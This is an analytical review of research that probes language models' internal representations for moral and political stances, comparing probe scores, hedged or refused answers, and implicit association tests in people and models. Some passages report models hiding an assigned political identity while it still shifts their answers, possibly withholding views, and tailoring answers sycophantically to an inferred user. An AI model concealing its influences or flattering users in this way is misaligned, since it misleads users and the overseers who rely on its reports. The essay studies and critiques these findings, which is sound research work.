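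Reblitz-Richardson wanted to know whether the direction for a dilemma is just a combination of the directions for its two concerns. He measured how much of it lies in the plane those two directions span:

S = squared length of the dilemma direction's projection onto the plane

The dilemma direction has length 1, so S is 1 if the direction lies in the plane and 0 if it is perpendicular to the plane. If its components along two perpendicular axes in the plane are 0.25 and 0.23, S is 0.0625 + 0.0529, or about 0.12.

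On average, the plane spanned by a dilemma's two concerns contained 0.118 of the dilemma's direction, compared with 0.044 for planes spanned by two concerns that were not part of the dilemma. So a dilemma between care and authority has something in common with texts about care and texts about authority, but about 88% of its direction lies outside that plane. Dilemmas that shared a concern also had more similar directions than those that didn't, with average cosine similarities of 0.273 and 0.196 at the layer with the largest difference.

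Reblitz-Richardson concludes that the model represents "moral tension itself, not a pre-resolved judgment". The experiment supports the claim about tension better than the claim about judgment. The training labels distinguish dilemmas from neutral texts but don't record whether the nurse acted wrongly, so the probes weren't trained to detect a judgment. The model may still represent a judgment that another probe could find.

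The two concerns contributed about equally to the part of the dilemma direction that lies in their plane, with an average balance of 0.486. That figure describes directions fitted to 16 training pairs, and it doesn't mean that the model treats the nurse's choice as evenly balanced.

The nurse's story would get a high score from such a probe because it contains a conflict, and someone who mistook the probe for a readout of wrongness could conclude that she acted wrongly. But the story might get the same score if nearly everyone approved of what she did, because the probe doesn't detect which side people take. Someone could also make the reverse mistake and take a confident score as a sign that people agree, but Canavan and colleagues' confident scores for disputed political claims suggest that it isn't.

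### Missing tests on moral cases

None of the studies above compares a moral probe, a token-level verdict and a stated percentage with many people's votes on the same contested cases. The survey and election studies use shares of respondents or voters, but they cover opinions and parties rather than moral cases. The calibration studies use questions with correct answers. Reblitz-Richardson uses moral dilemmas but has no votes on them.

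Scruples, the collection of Reddit conflicts, is an obvious place to start, but with a median of eight votes per story, its shares are imprecise. If the true share of people who condemn an act is 0.6, the share among n random voters typically misses it by

√(0.6 × 0.4 / n)

If the true share of people who hold a verdict is 0.60, the share observed in a sample of votes has a standard error of 0.17 with eight votes and 0.05 with 100. A probe that gave exactly 0.60 would therefore often look badly wrong on a story with eight votes, so the test should use stories with many votes or estimate this sampling noise separately.

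The probe should be trained on individual votes and tested on stories from another source. The model should get the same training stories, as examples or for recalibration, and should give both its own verdict and an estimate of the percentage of people who would condemn the act. The baselines should include a constant score and the average share of condemning votes on similar stories. If the probe had a better Brier score than the model's answers and all the baselines, that would be good evidence that it detects disagreement the model doesn't report.

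Another test would ask raters both whether an act is wrong and how wrong it is. Comparing petty acts that everyone condemns with grave acts that divide people would then show whether a score of 0.6 reflects the share of raters who call an act wrong or how wrong they think it is.

To test whether a probe detects a moral conflict or how the conflict is resolved, a researcher could write two versions of the nurse's story. The patient begs for the painkiller in the first and has clearly refused it in the second. Both versions contain a conflict with the hospital's rules, but people would probably judge the nurse much more harshly in the second. A probe for moral tension could give the two versions similar scores, whereas a probe for wrongness should score the second much higher.

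## Political and moral leanings behind hedges and refusals

A model may give neither a verdict nor a percentage on a contested question. For example, many models asked whether abortion should be legal list arguments on both sides or reply that they have no personal view. A probe still returns a score for the same prompt, but that score may not be the opinion the model declined to give. Most research on this concerns politics rather than morality, because party membership and voting records provide plenty of labels.

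A political score can reflect three things. A model may represent which side a text belongs to without favouring that side. It may predict what some person or group would say, which is what the survey probes in the previous section did. Or it may lean to one side itself, so that its answers favour that side when nothing in the prompt calls for it. A probe can be very accurate at either of the first two even if the model has no leaning.

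Researchers don't always distinguish a model's own political leaning from its ability to recognize the leaning of a statement. In *Fine-Grained Interpretation of Political Opinions in Large Language Models*, Hu, Yang and colleagues (2025) feed a model left-wing and right-wing statements and predict each statement's side from the hidden states. They describe this as detecting the model's "internal stance", but the labels record the side of each statement, so high accuracy only shows that the model can tell the two kinds of statement apart.

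### Voting records and tweets

Kim, Evans and Schein (2025), in *Linear Representations of Political Perspective Emerge in Large Language Models*, used the voting records of 552 American politicians. Political scientists summarise such records in a score called DW-NOMINATE, which runs from −1 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative). Kim and colleagues asked three small chat models for a statement by each politician and started each reply with "In 2019, [name] said that". They trained a linear probe on the output of each attention head to predict the politician's score. For the best head in each model, the rank correlation between predicted and actual scores was about 0.85, compared with about 0.15 when they shuffled the labels.

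The prompts contained little besides a name, so the models might have memorised the published scores. To test this, Kim and colleagues applied the same probes to prompts naming 400 news outlets. The probes' predictions correlated at 0.72 to 0.80 with human ratings of each outlet's slant, which suggests that the probes had found a more general liberal–conservative direction.

The labels still describe the person or outlet the model is imitating. When the probe scored one model's essay on immigration token by token, the score was liberal while the text listed the benefits of immigration and conservative while it listed the problems. The probe more likely tracks the side the text is currently presenting than the model's opinion, which would have had to change halfway through the essay.

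Tam (2026), in *The Amplifying Mirror*, instead used party labels for 190,491 tweets by sitting members of Congress. At each layer of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a probe predicted the author's party from the hidden state of the tweet's last token. Accuracy was poor in the earliest layers, but the AUC passed 0.92 by layer 14. Tam chose layer 18 for further work because the direction was stable at that layer and later layers could still respond to changes made there.

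Either direction summarizes politics crudely. Hu and colleagues point out that a party can be far right on immigration and left-wing on economics, so they use four separate scales. In Llama 3 8B, they found that hidden states for right-wing statements about markets partly overlapped with those for left-wing statements about civil liberties. In *Probing Political Ideology in Large Language Models*, Zhang (2025) steered a model along directions fitted to DW-NOMINATE scores. The effects carried over well to detecting political bias in text but less well to simulating how people vote. A single number for a model's "leaning" may therefore combine several things that don't vary together.

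### Why 64.4% and 0.945 don't measure a gap

When Tam prompted the model to name the party behind each tweet, it was right 64.4% of the time. The probe's AUC at layer 18 was 0.945, or 0.935 with cross-validation. Tam notes that accuracy and AUC measure different things, but still concludes that the model encodes much more about party than it reports.

The figures can't support that conclusion, because a single set of scores can produce both figures. Suppose there were equally many tweets from each party, the scores for each party were bell-shaped with equal spread, and the model's own preference for the answer "Republican" ranked the tweets with an AUC of 0.945. The best cut-off would give an accuracy of about 87%. But if the model were heavily biased towards answering "Democrat", it might label more than 99% of Democratic tweets correctly and only 29% of Republican ones. Its accuracy would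 then be 64.4%, even though it ranked the tweets exactly as well as the probe did.

Tam also points out that many tweets carry no partisan signal, such as a senator's annual "Happy Festivus". These tweets lower the accuracy of prompted answers, but they would lower a probe's accuracy too. A fair comparison would use the AUC of the model's answer probabilities and test on politicians absent from the probe's training data, since a probe can learn the habits of individual authors.

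Even a real gap would concern only the first of the three abilities. It would show that the model's internal representations identify a tweet's party more accurately than its answers do, but it would not be evidence of which party's policies the model favours.

### *The Neutral Mask*

In *The Neutral Mask*, Tam (2026) tests how post-training affects this direction by running 84 unfinished sentences through the base and post-trained versions of Llama 3.1 8B. Some concern contested issues ("Abortion access in America should be..."), while others concern history, science or everyday matters ("The best way to cook a steak is..."). For each prompt, Tam took the layer 18 hidden state h and computed the score h·w, where w is the direction learned from the tweets. Positive scores are on the Republican side.

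| Scores on 84 prompts | Pretrained | Post-trained |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest | −0.500 | −0.011 |
| Highest | 1.253 | 0.388 |
| Range | 1.753 | 0.399 |
| Average | 0.101 | 0.169 |
| Standard deviation | 0.235 | 0.07 |

Post-training cut the range by more than three quarters, and the text changed similarly. The pretrained model continued the abortion sentence with "a right, not a privilege" and wrote that Medicare for All would "be a disaster for the American people". The post-trained model called abortion a complex and sensitive topic and began listing arguments for and against. Tam reports that the post-trained model's text was balanced on all 84 prompts.

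Nearly all the scores were positive, though, with an average of +0.169. If they measured a hidden opinion, the model would be a Republican that had learned to sound neutral. It would also be more Republican than Republican politicians, whose own tweets average only 0.080 on this axis, even on prompts that have nothing to do with politics.

Tam rejects that reading after splitting the average score into parts with a sparse autoencoder trained on the congressional tweets:

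| Part of the score | Value |
|---|---|
| Constant, the same for every prompt | 0.114 |
| Active features | 0.041 |
| Reconstruction error | 0.013 |

The constant accounts for about two-thirds of the score. It is the same for abortion and for steak, so it can't reflect an opinion about either. Most of the contribution from active features comes from one feature that responds to formal writing with numbered points and cited statistics. Republicans wrote 18 of the 20 tweets that Tam counts for this feature, so writing in this style moves a model's score slightly towards the Republican side. Tam also identified five features for recognisable political content, such as attacks on President Biden, but all five were inactive in the post-trained model on every prompt.

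Tam's explanation of the constant, that it reflects the tweets' average position on the axis, is less convincing. Democratic tweets average −0.086 and Republican ones 0.080, so no mixture of the two can average 0.114. Either the constant is not the tweets' average or the figures use different scales. Either way, zero is roughly the midpoint between two groups of tweets, and there is no reason for a neutral sentence about cooking to score zero. A better zero point would be the average score of clearly non-political prompts.

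The before-and-after comparison has another weakness, which Tam acknowledges in a footnote. The direction w comes from the post-trained model, and the pretrained model may represent party along a different direction, so its scores on this axis "should not be interpreted as carrying partisan valence". The prompt about the conservative Heritage Foundation scored highest, and the pretrained model continued it in the foundation's own voice, so the text does seem to follow the scores. But we would also expect a prompt that names a conservative organisation to score high if the axis tracks which side a text is about. Measuring how much partisan variation post-training removed would require a probe trained on the pretrained model. It would also help to measure the range along random directions, since post-training may have made the hidden states for these prompts more alike in general.

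### Whether the direction affects the text

In *The Amplifying Mirror*, steering the post-trained model leftward along the political direction made it write that Medicare for All would be "more equitable and effective", while steering it rightward produced "a nightmare for taxpayers". Steering didn't change its advice about which car to buy. Kim and colleagues also shifted essays in the intended direction on all nine issues they tested, though the correlation between steering strength and the essay's slant was only 0.38 to 0.61.

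The direction can influence the text, but that doesn't mean it stores the model's opinion, because the same model reached opposite conclusions depending on which way it was pushed. When Tam removed the direction altogether, the model still took a side, writing that Medicare for All would be "a step back for patient care and physician autonomy".

*The Neutral Mask* makes the stronger claim that post-training severs the path from political features to text. Pushing the pretrained model along a feature for progressive advocacy made its text more progressive, while the same push left the post-trained model's text balanced. This is good evidence that the post-trained model resists such pushes. But "severs" is hard to reconcile with the earlier study, in which steering along the full direction reversed the same model's conclusions. The pushes along single features were also much weaker, moving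 the score by at most 1.46, compared with 12 for the strongest push along the full direction. Tam adds that the scores shifted equally in both models, but they had to, because adding a fixed vector to h changes h·w by the same amount in any model.

### A concealed view

If a political score can't explain a model's refusal, we need other evidence. One possible explanation is that the model has a view and withholds it.

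Developers train models to be reticent. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) lists balanced perspectives on controversial topics as a default that businesses using the model can turn off, for example for debate practice. Fortune (2025) reported that the company had also instructed Claude to avoid unsolicited political opinions. Such a policy explains why a model hedges but doesn't show whether it has a view that it is withholding.

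Chupilkin (2026) looked for concealed views in *Hidden Topics* with a list experiment, a survey method for embarrassing questions. The model reads four factual statements, two true and two false, and reports only how many it agrees with. In other runs, the list includes a fifth statement, such as "Torture can sometimes be justified". To take invented numbers, if the average count rose from 2.0 to 2.3, researchers would infer that the model agreed with the fifth statement in 30% of runs.

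Claude Sonnet 4.5 never said yes when asked directly about torture, mass surveillance, discrimination or a nuclear first strike, but its counts rose for all four. Gemini 2.0 Flash said yes only to surveillance, and its counts also rose for all four. GPT-5 approved only of surveillance under both methods. Adding an obviously false statement, that the sun rises in the west, didn't raise any model's count, so longer lists alone don't explain the increases.

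The misplaced-threshold problem arises here again and is a simpler explanation than concealment. When Chupilkin asked for agreement on a scale from 0 to 100, the models gave some support to more of the statements, though mostly well below 50. A model with 30% support for a statement could answer No every time to a direct question and still add 0.3 to the average count. A harmless but disputed statement would therefore be a better control than a plainly false one. Chupilkin also warns against treating the results as a model's "true beliefs".

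Models can conceal a political influence when told to. In *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026), a model playing a Democrat or a Republican mentioned that identity in 18 to 89% of its written reasoning. When instructed to hide the identity, it never mentioned it, but its answers still shifted. The researchers knew what the model was hiding because they had assigned the identity themselves. With an ordinary refusal, researchers have no such independent knowledge of what the model might be hiding. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) raises the possibility that models represent sensitive positions they don't express, but found no sign of this in an initial screening of the text.

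### No settled view

A model may also decline because nothing in it consistently favours one side. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, put standard political questionnaires to six models and changed only what the user said about themselves. The table shows how often the models' answers were closer to those of Democrats than of Republicans, on the 500 survey questions that divide the parties most:

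| User's introduction | Closer to Democrats |
|---|---|
| None | 70–77% |
| "As a progressive Democrat..." | 85–93% |
| "As a conservative Republican..." | 14–43% |

Studies usually find that models lean left. This holds when the user gives no identity, but it reverses when the user is a conservative. Törnberg and Schimmel suggest that models treat an unidentified user as a left-leaning researcher. When they asked the models which answer such a user wanted to hear, the models picked the Democratic one 75% of the time.

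These results are evidence against a fixed opinion that the model states in every conversation, but the model could still have a fixed opinion and depart from it when a different answer would please the user. To test for this, a researcher would need an internal readout of the model's stance with each introduction.

Other evidence suggests that some stances are fairly settled but many are not. *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine models on 24 political issues and found the same stance under every prompting strategy in 118 of the 216 model-issue pairs, or 55%. *Templated or fully synthetic?* (2026) found that a model's answers moved towards the user's position only within limits that depended on the topic, and that it consistently opposed whichever side started a military operation. "No settled view" may therefore be an accurate description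 of the same model on some issues but not on others.

### A lack of ability

Kabir (2025), in *When Models Refuse*, proposes that some refusals occur because the model can't argue the requested position. The paper calls this ability *ideological depth*. A model has more ideological depth if it can follow instructions to adopt different political views and if its hidden states contain more distinct political features.

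Kabir compared Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B on 126 political questions. When told to answer as a conservative, Gemma generally did so, while Llama often refused, especially on divisive social issues. When Kabir steered the models towards conservative answers, Gemma again changed its answers and Llama mostly refused more. Using public sparse autoencoders, Kabir counted 7.3 times as many active features per question in Gemma as in Llama. Removing 71 of Gemma's most prominent political features made it refuse much more often.

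The removal experiment shows that damaging a model's features can cause refusals. But removing any 71 features might do the same, and Kabir accepts that some of the failures may come from a general loss of ability. The feature counts also depend on two separately trained autoencoders, and the one for Llama was trained on the pretrained model rather than the post-trained one.

Tam's results also count against this explanation for Llama. *The Amplifying Mirror* steered the same post-trained model into producing fluent conservative arguments about health care. Llama can evidently produce at least some of the arguments it refuses to give when instructed, although health care may be easier than the social issues on which it refused most.

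*What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026) tested whether Chinese models could classify the same political items they had refused to act on. This is a useful check on whether a model understands the request, but a model could classify a position correctly and still be unable to argue for it. Explicitly asking the model to write the best case for each side would be a stronger test of ability.

The three accounts predict different results:

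| Account | If the user's stated politics change | If the task is to argue each side |
|---|---|---|
| Concealed view | The stance readout stays the same, even if the answer moves | The model argues both sides |
| No settled view | The readout moves with the answer | The model argues both sides |
| Lack of ability | The model still refuses or answers poorly | The model fails on at least one side |

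Even here, a moving readout might only track which answer the model is expected to give, as in the "opposite day" experiment.

### Forced choices and open answers

A model's apparent politics can depend on the answer format. Questionnaires that allow only "agree" or "disagree" tend to place models on the left. In *The Neutral Mask*, Llama's open-ended text was balanced, while its readout was on the Republican side. Tam argues that the forced format makes a model appear to lean one way because a model that would normally present both sides has to pick one.

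*Mind the Gap* (2026) asked 24 models about their preferences and let them answer "equal preference" or "depends" instead of choosing a side. Depending on the model, they gave one of these two answers 48.2% to 100% of the time. A forced choice would have counted every such answer as a preference for one side.

A forced choice is still informative if a model picks the same side across wordings, option orders and users. That consistency shows a tendency, perhaps a slight one, that matters whenever someone makes the model decide.

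Open answers have their own problems. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) collected answers of up to 50 words and had three other models rate them on the same five-point scale as the multiple-choice answers. To reduce refusals, its open prompts didn't ask for the model's own opinion. This makes the answers closer to those in ordinary use, but they may describe a debate without taking a position.

### Current audits of refusals

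*Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (Timoneda, 2026) measured refusals directly in 7,500 scripted conversations with six current systems. In most conversations, a user revealed a position through small talk, then asked a question such as "So should abortion be legal?" and pressed twice for a direct answer. Timoneda counted a reply as a refusal if it described both sides without endorsing either. He also ran the conversations with a trivial question, whether pineapple belongs on pizza.

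| System | Refusals on abortion | Refusals on pizza |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 7% | 0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 76% | 6% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 78% | 58% |
| Grok 4.3 | 85% | 1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 92% | 1% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 100% | 27% |

The abortion figures cover all three replies, but the pizza figures cover only the first. All six systems moved towards the user's taste in pizza when they answered. Timoneda concludes that their restraint on politics is a policy, not an inability. The pizza result shows that most of them can take a position, but arguing for a view on abortion requires more than agreeing about a topping, so the result is only modest evidence against Kabir's account.

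When asked about abortion, Claude took a position in 35% of its replies to strongly conservative users but in only about 3% of its replies to everyone else. A simple inability to discuss the topic wouldn't produce refusals that depend on the user. When DeepSeek answered, its average position ranged from 0.09 with strong conservatives to 8.21 with strong liberals, on a scale from 0 (illegal in all cases) to 10 (legal in all cases). If DeepSeek had a single concealed view, its answers to at least one of these groups stated the opposite.

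Many audits score a refusal as the midpoint of the scale. This makes DeepSeek look moderate, although it gave strong conservatives some of the most extreme answers in the study. Leaving refusals out has the opposite problem, since the remaining answers come from an unusual minority of conversations. It is better to report a system's refusal rate and its answers separately.

Audits that count only explicit refusals can also miss many evasive answers. In *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, 23% of the answers to political requests in Chinese redirected the user or gave heavily qualified help without openly refusing, compared with 2% in English.

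Refusals are much rarer when the user wants help with a task. In *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026), five current models declined only 1 to 10% of requests, with Claude Opus 4.7 at 3%. *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (2026) gave six models writing tasks on 107 Swedish political issues, and no model mostly refused on any neutrally worded issue. GPT mostly wrote balanced text on 77 of the issues. These low refusal rates suggest that current models can usually write about politics but avoid presenting a position as their own. The rates don't show a political leaning, since a model that writes a one-sided essay on request is following an instruction.

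### Abortion and euthanasia as moral questions

No published study seems to have used a probe to read a moral verdict on abortion or euthanasia from a model that declines to give one. Abortion appears often in the political studies, but their labels are parties, voting scores or positions on the law. Someone can think abortion is morally wrong but should be legal, so none of these labels can stand in for a moral verdict. Euthanasia doesn't divide American politicians as neatly by party, so a party probe would be even less useful there.

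Existing moral probes don't measure which side a model leans towards on a contested question. Huang and colleagues' probes read ethical frameworks, but two models can both reason about consequences and still disagree about euthanasia. *Representational alignment yields generalizable safety in language models* (2026) trained linear probes to recover a ten-part profile of how people categorise an act morally, with categories such as care and harm. In the best model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the probes explained at most 26% of the variation. The curves across layers were similar in pretrained and post-trained versions of the same model, so post-training doesn't seem to have reorganised this information much. But the profile describes which moral concerns an act raises, and people on both sides of the euthanasia debate can appeal to care.

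A direct test could train a probe on the model's verdicts on moral questions that it answers freely and consistently, excluding euthanasia, and then apply the probe to euthanasia prompts on which the model hedges. A concealed view would become a serious possibility if the readout favoured the same side for religious and secular users, reversed when the question was reversed, and predicted what the model said once an operator had turned off the instruction to be balanced. A readout near the middle could mean either that the model has no settled view or that the probe doesn't work on euthanasia.

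## Implicit and explicit attitudes in psychology

Psychologists have long faced a similar problem with people, who may also hold views they don't state. They distinguish *explicit attitudes*, which people report when asked, from *implicit attitudes*, which researchers try to infer from indirect measures such as reaction times. The best-known indirect measure, the Implicit Association Test (IAT), once seemed to reveal attitudes that people were too polite to report, much as probes now seem to reveal judgments that language models don't state.

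### How the test works

The IAT measures how quickly someone sorts words and pictures with two keys. In a test about race, the seven blocks might run as follows:

1. The person sorts faces, pressing the left key for Black faces and the right key for White ones.
2. They sort words, with good words such as "joyful" on the left and bad words such as "nasty" on the right.
3. They sort both together. Black faces and good words share the left key, and White faces and bad words share the right.
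4. They do the same again for longer.
5. They sort only faces, with the sides swapped.
6. They sort both together again, but now White faces share a key with good words and Black faces with bad ones.
7. They repeat this for longer.

If someone is faster when White faces share a key with good words, researchers infer that they associate White people with good things more strongly than they do Black people. The score, called D, is

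D = (average time with Black and good paired − average time with White and good paired) / standard deviation of all the times

For example, if the averages were 900 and 780 milliseconds and the standard deviation were 300, D would be 0.4. *A Comparative Investigation of the Predictive Validity of Four Indirect Measures* (Axt, Buttrick and Feng, 2023) reports an average D of 0.35 for its volunteers on the race test.

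It was tempting to read scores on the Implicit Association Test as what people really think, because the test gives them little time to choose a flattering response and many who report egalitarian views still show a preference on it. In *Invalid Claims About the Validity of Implicit Association Tests*, Schimmack (2021), a critic of the test, quotes its developers calling it "the clearest window now available into a region of the mind" that questions can't reach. They later described it more modestly, as a measure of the strength of associations between concepts. Schimmack compares this to saying that an old thermometer measures the expansion of mercury, which is true but isn't why anyone uses a thermometer.

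### Correlations with self-report and other tests

If the IAT gets past polite answers, it should sometimes disagree with self-report, but it should agree with other indirect measures. One of these is evaluative priming, in which a face flashes up just before a word and researchers time how quickly the person identifies the word as good or bad. Schimmack gives these correlations from a single dataset:

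| Subject | Self-report and IAT | Self-report and priming | IAT and priming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 0.31 | 0.15 | 0.24 |
| Political orientation | 0.63 | 0.39 | 0.38 |
| Self-esteem | 0.13 | −0.05 | 0.02 |

On all three subjects, the IAT agrees more closely with self-report than with the other indirect test. This is hard to explain if both indirect tests measure an attitude that self-report misses.

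Noise explains some of it. When people in Axt and colleagues' study took the same test twice, their scores correlated at only 0.35 for the IAT and 0.13 for priming. Even if two tests measured exactly the same thing, random error would limit the correlation between them to about

√(reliability of the first × reliability of the second)

For these two tests, the limit is √(0.35 × 0.13), or 0.21. The correlation in Axt and colleagues' data was 0.15, about 70% of the limit, so the tests may have more in common than they appear to from the raw figures. But one person's score on a test this noisy is a poor basis for telling them what they really think.

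The race IAT seems to measure something stable, but imprecisely. Schimmack cites a study in which more than 3,000 medical students took the test three times over six years. Their first and last scores correlated at 0.40, about the same as scores from consecutive sessions.

### Predicting what people do

Axt and colleagues compared four indirect measures in 206,290 sessions on ten subjects, including race, age, religion and weight. Participants also answered questions about 250 outcomes, such as the policies they supported and their past contact with a group. The IAT's average correlation with these outcomes was 0.08, and the other three measures averaged 0.03 to 0.10. A correlation of 0.08 accounts for less than 1% of the variation in an outcome. Dividing by √0.35 to correct for the IAT's retest reliability raises the correlation only to about 0.13.

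The outcomes were all self-reported, which may have put the indirect measures at a disadvantage. Axt and colleagues point out that such measures might better predict more automatic behaviour, such as body language. But *Predicting Behavior With Implicit Measures* (Meissner, Grigutsch and colleagues, 2019) reviewed two decades of research and also concluded that the IAT predicts behaviour weakly, with a negligible improvement over self-report alone when the two are combined.

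### What defenders reply

The IAT's defenders argue that it can be useful in some cases even if its average performance is weak. An indirect measure is useful if it has *incremental validity*, meaning that it improves on predictions from self-report alone. In Axt and colleagues' study, the IAT did so for 34.8% of the outcomes, and a version that measures attitudes toward only one group, such as older people, did so for 63.6%.

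Implicit tests may also predict an outcome better when they match it more closely. Kurdi, Carroll and Banaji (2021), in *Specificity and incremental predictive validity of implicit attitudes*, built an IAT about hair, using drawings of the same dark-skinned women with either straight or curly hair. They then asked White Americans about a real legal case in which a Black woman alleged discrimination because of her hair. In two studies, one preregistered, the hair test helped predict support for her even after they accounted for two self-report scales and an ordinary race IAT. A general race test might miss attitudes about hair, just as a probe trained on theft might miss cruelty.

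How much indirect measures add to self-report depends on the statistical model. Schimmack and two defenders of the Implicit Association Test (IAT), Vianello and Bar-Anan, fitted different models to the same data on past voting. The defenders' model gave the implicit measure of politics a weight of 0.66 and the explicit measure 0.10, while Schimmack's gave them 0.11 and 0.71. The implicit and explicit factors correlated at about 0.9 in the defenders' model, so the data contain very little information about which one predicts voting. Schimmack also cites a meta-analysis, used by the defenders themselves, according to which even a perfectly reliable IAT would explain only about 2% of the variation beyond what self-report explains.

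Another reply is that self-report and indirect measures should diverge most on socially sensitive subjects, where people have a reason to adjust their answers. *Capturing doping attitudes by self-report declarations and implicit assessment* states this expectation for stigmatized subjects. The lower correlation for race (0.31) than for political orientation (0.63) fits it. Axt and colleagues' results fit less well. Across their ten subjects, the IAT agreed with self-report most on sexuality (0.35) and race (0.28), both very sensitive, and much less on age (0.13). Sensitivity may affect the correlation, but it clearly isn't the main influence.

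### Two attitudes, one attitude or a mere association

Suppose someone reports no racial preference, but their IAT score indicates a preference for White people. Even if the score is accurate, psychologists could explain the difference in at least three ways.

The person may hold two attitudes. On this view, an attitude acquired later in life doesn't always replace an earlier one. Someone raised among prejudiced people may sincerely come to reject their views and still react in the old way when there is no time to think. The questionnaire and the test would then each accurately measure a different attitude.

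Alternatively, the person may have one attitude but more chance to edit it on the questionnaire than on the IAT. The idea that the IAT shows what people really think relies on this interpretation. If it is right, the gap between the two measures should shrink when people have no reason to hide anything. Schimmack also thinks that the two kinds of measure mostly reflect one attitude, but he attributes their low correlations to measurement error rather than concealment.

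The third possibility is that the test detects an association the person doesn't endorse. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (Apsel and Jones, 2026) describes the view that such associations come from patterns in a person's surroundings, whatever that person believes. Simple statistical models of word co-occurrence, trained on ordinary text, reproduce many IAT results. People also show indirect negative associations with the word "cause", which tends to appear near words like "damage" and "illness", although they rate it as neutral and presumably aren't concealing a dislike of it.

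Under this interpretation, the score still matters, because an association can affect what people do even if they reject it. But it would be odd to call the score their real opinion. The three interpretations can also each be right about different people or subjects.

### Word association tests for language models

Language models don't have reaction times that researchers could interpret in the same way, so tests inspired by the IAT use the models' answers instead. Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*, gave models a list of words and asked them to write one of two names or group labels after each. For a list of family words and office words, with the names Julia and Ben, the score is

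bias = share of Julia's words that are about family + share of Ben's words that are about the office − 1

If each name gets seven words, and five of the seven fit the stereotype for that name, the bias is 5/7 + 5/7 − 1, or about 0.43. An even split gives 0, and a completely stereotyped split gives 1.

The eight models, from 2023 and 2024, included GPT-4, which did very well on explicit tests. When a question about a social group didn't contain enough information for an answer, GPT-4 gave that as its answer 98% of the time. But in one word association test, it assigned all eight positive words to "white" and all eight negative words to "black". Across the models, Bai and colleagues found bias on 19 of 21 stereotypes.

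They also asked for decisions, such as which of Julia and Ben should lead a workshop on weddings and which should lead one on management. In GPT-4, a one-point increase in word association bias multiplied the odds of a discriminatory decision by about 2.7. But the model did both tasks in the same prompt, so its word choices may have influenced its decisions.

Bai and colleagues also compared the word test with a measure based on embeddings, the vectors that models use to represent text. The two were only moderately correlated across GPT-4 prompts (0.36), although the embeddings came from other OpenAI models. For Llama 3 8B, they could use the model's own embeddings, and the word test again predicted decisions better than the embedding measure did. An internal measure is therefore not necessarily a better guide to a model's behaviour.

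### *Aligned but Blind*

In *Aligned but Blind*, Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025) looked inside models for the cause of this pattern. They first compared the pretrained and post-trained versions of Llama 3 70B. In the explicit test, they asked the model whether it agreed with statements linking "black" to guilt, weapons or negative words. In the implicit test, they asked it to pair the words itself, so an unbiased model would score about 50%.

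| Biased responses | Pretrained | Post-trained |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit test | 49.6% | 8.1% |
| Implicit test | 64.1% | 91.4% |

Sun and colleagues propose that the post-trained model often treats "black" and "white" in the implicit test as colours. This could explain its biased pairings without assuming that post-training taught it to hide a prejudice. When they replaced these words with names typical of Black and White Americans, the rate of biased pairings fell to 38.5%.

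To test the explanation, they took the hidden states for "black" and "white" from the word association prompts in Llama 3 8B and inserted them into another prompt, which asked whether a masked word referred to race or colour. In the post-trained model, the inserted states favoured "colour", while in the pretrained model they favoured neither answer strongly. States from prompts with racially distinctive names favoured "race".

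They then replaced the hidden states for the two words in the implicit test with states from the phrase "Race: black and white". This reduced biased pairings from 97.3% to 71.2%, and replacing states in early layers worked best. Making the model represent race more clearly therefore made its answers less biased. If the implicit test had revealed a racial judgment that the model was suppressing, we would expect the opposite.

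Fine-tuning the model to read the words as racial had a larger effect, reducing biased pairings to about 42%. But some training examples also described racial disparities and corporate bias, so the model may have learned to avoid stereotypes as well as to notice race.

These results are hard to combine because the contrast between a low explicit score and a high implicit score comes from the 70-billion-parameter model, while the interventions used the 8-billion-parameter model, which gave biased responses on 61.1% of the explicit prompts. Sun and colleagues may have found why the smaller model makes biased pairings, but not why the larger model passes the explicit test and fails the implicit one.

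They also define a pairing as biased if someone could plausibly interpret it as racial, even when the model seems to be treating the words as colours. That standard is reasonable for judging harm to readers, but poor for finding out what the model has evaluated. Similarly, a probe and a stated verdict can differ because they concern different questions.

### Do the two kinds of measure agree in models?

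In *Comparing Implicit and Explicit Language Attitudes toward the Dutch multiethnolect Straattaal*, Oldenhof, Rosseel and colleagues (2026) used similar tests to measure how strongly people and models associated Straattaal with a migration background. Straattaal is a Dutch street language with many words from Surinamese, Moroccan and other languages.

IAT scores and explicit ratings correlated at only 0.19 in 83 people, while the word association test and the ratings correlated at 0.58 in the models. Oldenhof and colleagues suggest that both measures may draw on the same learned associations in a model, and that models may lack the human division between automatic and deliberate thought.

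The two correlations aren't directly comparable, though. The one for people is across individuals, while the one for models is across seven models, each of which also answered as a speaker of Straattaal and as a non-speaker. Instructing the models to take these roles shifted both measures, which could raise the correlation even if the measures were less closely related in the models' ordinary answers.

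Oldenhof and colleagues also gave 40 people the word test they had given the models. In 100 of the 160 completed tests, people assigned every Straattaal word to the name associated with migration and every standard Dutch word to the other name. They had probably noticed the two categories and sorted the words deliberately. So even in people, this test doesn't seem to measure an automatic reaction, and there is little reason to call it implicit when a model takes it.

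*Do Large Language Models Walk Their Talk?* (Andric, 2025) found weaker agreement on altruism. It tested 24 models with a word test, a self-report questionnaire and forced choices, such as whether a friend should relax on Saturday or help a neighbour move. The three measures correlated at 0.22 to 0.36, and none of the correlations was statistically significant. With only 24 models, the study could easily have missed a moderate relationship. The word test asked whether words such as "generous" and "selfish" belong with self-interest or the interests of others. Nearly any model that knows English should do well on that, and 42% of the models scored above 0.9, which left little variation to correlate with the other measures.

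Andric also concludes that models overestimate their altruism, because their self-ratings averaged 77.5% of the way up the scale while they made the altruistic choice 65.6% of the time. This comparison has the same flaw as subtracting a Yes probability from a probe score, because there is no reason a rating of 5.65 out of 7 should correspond to making 77.5% of these particular choices altruistically.

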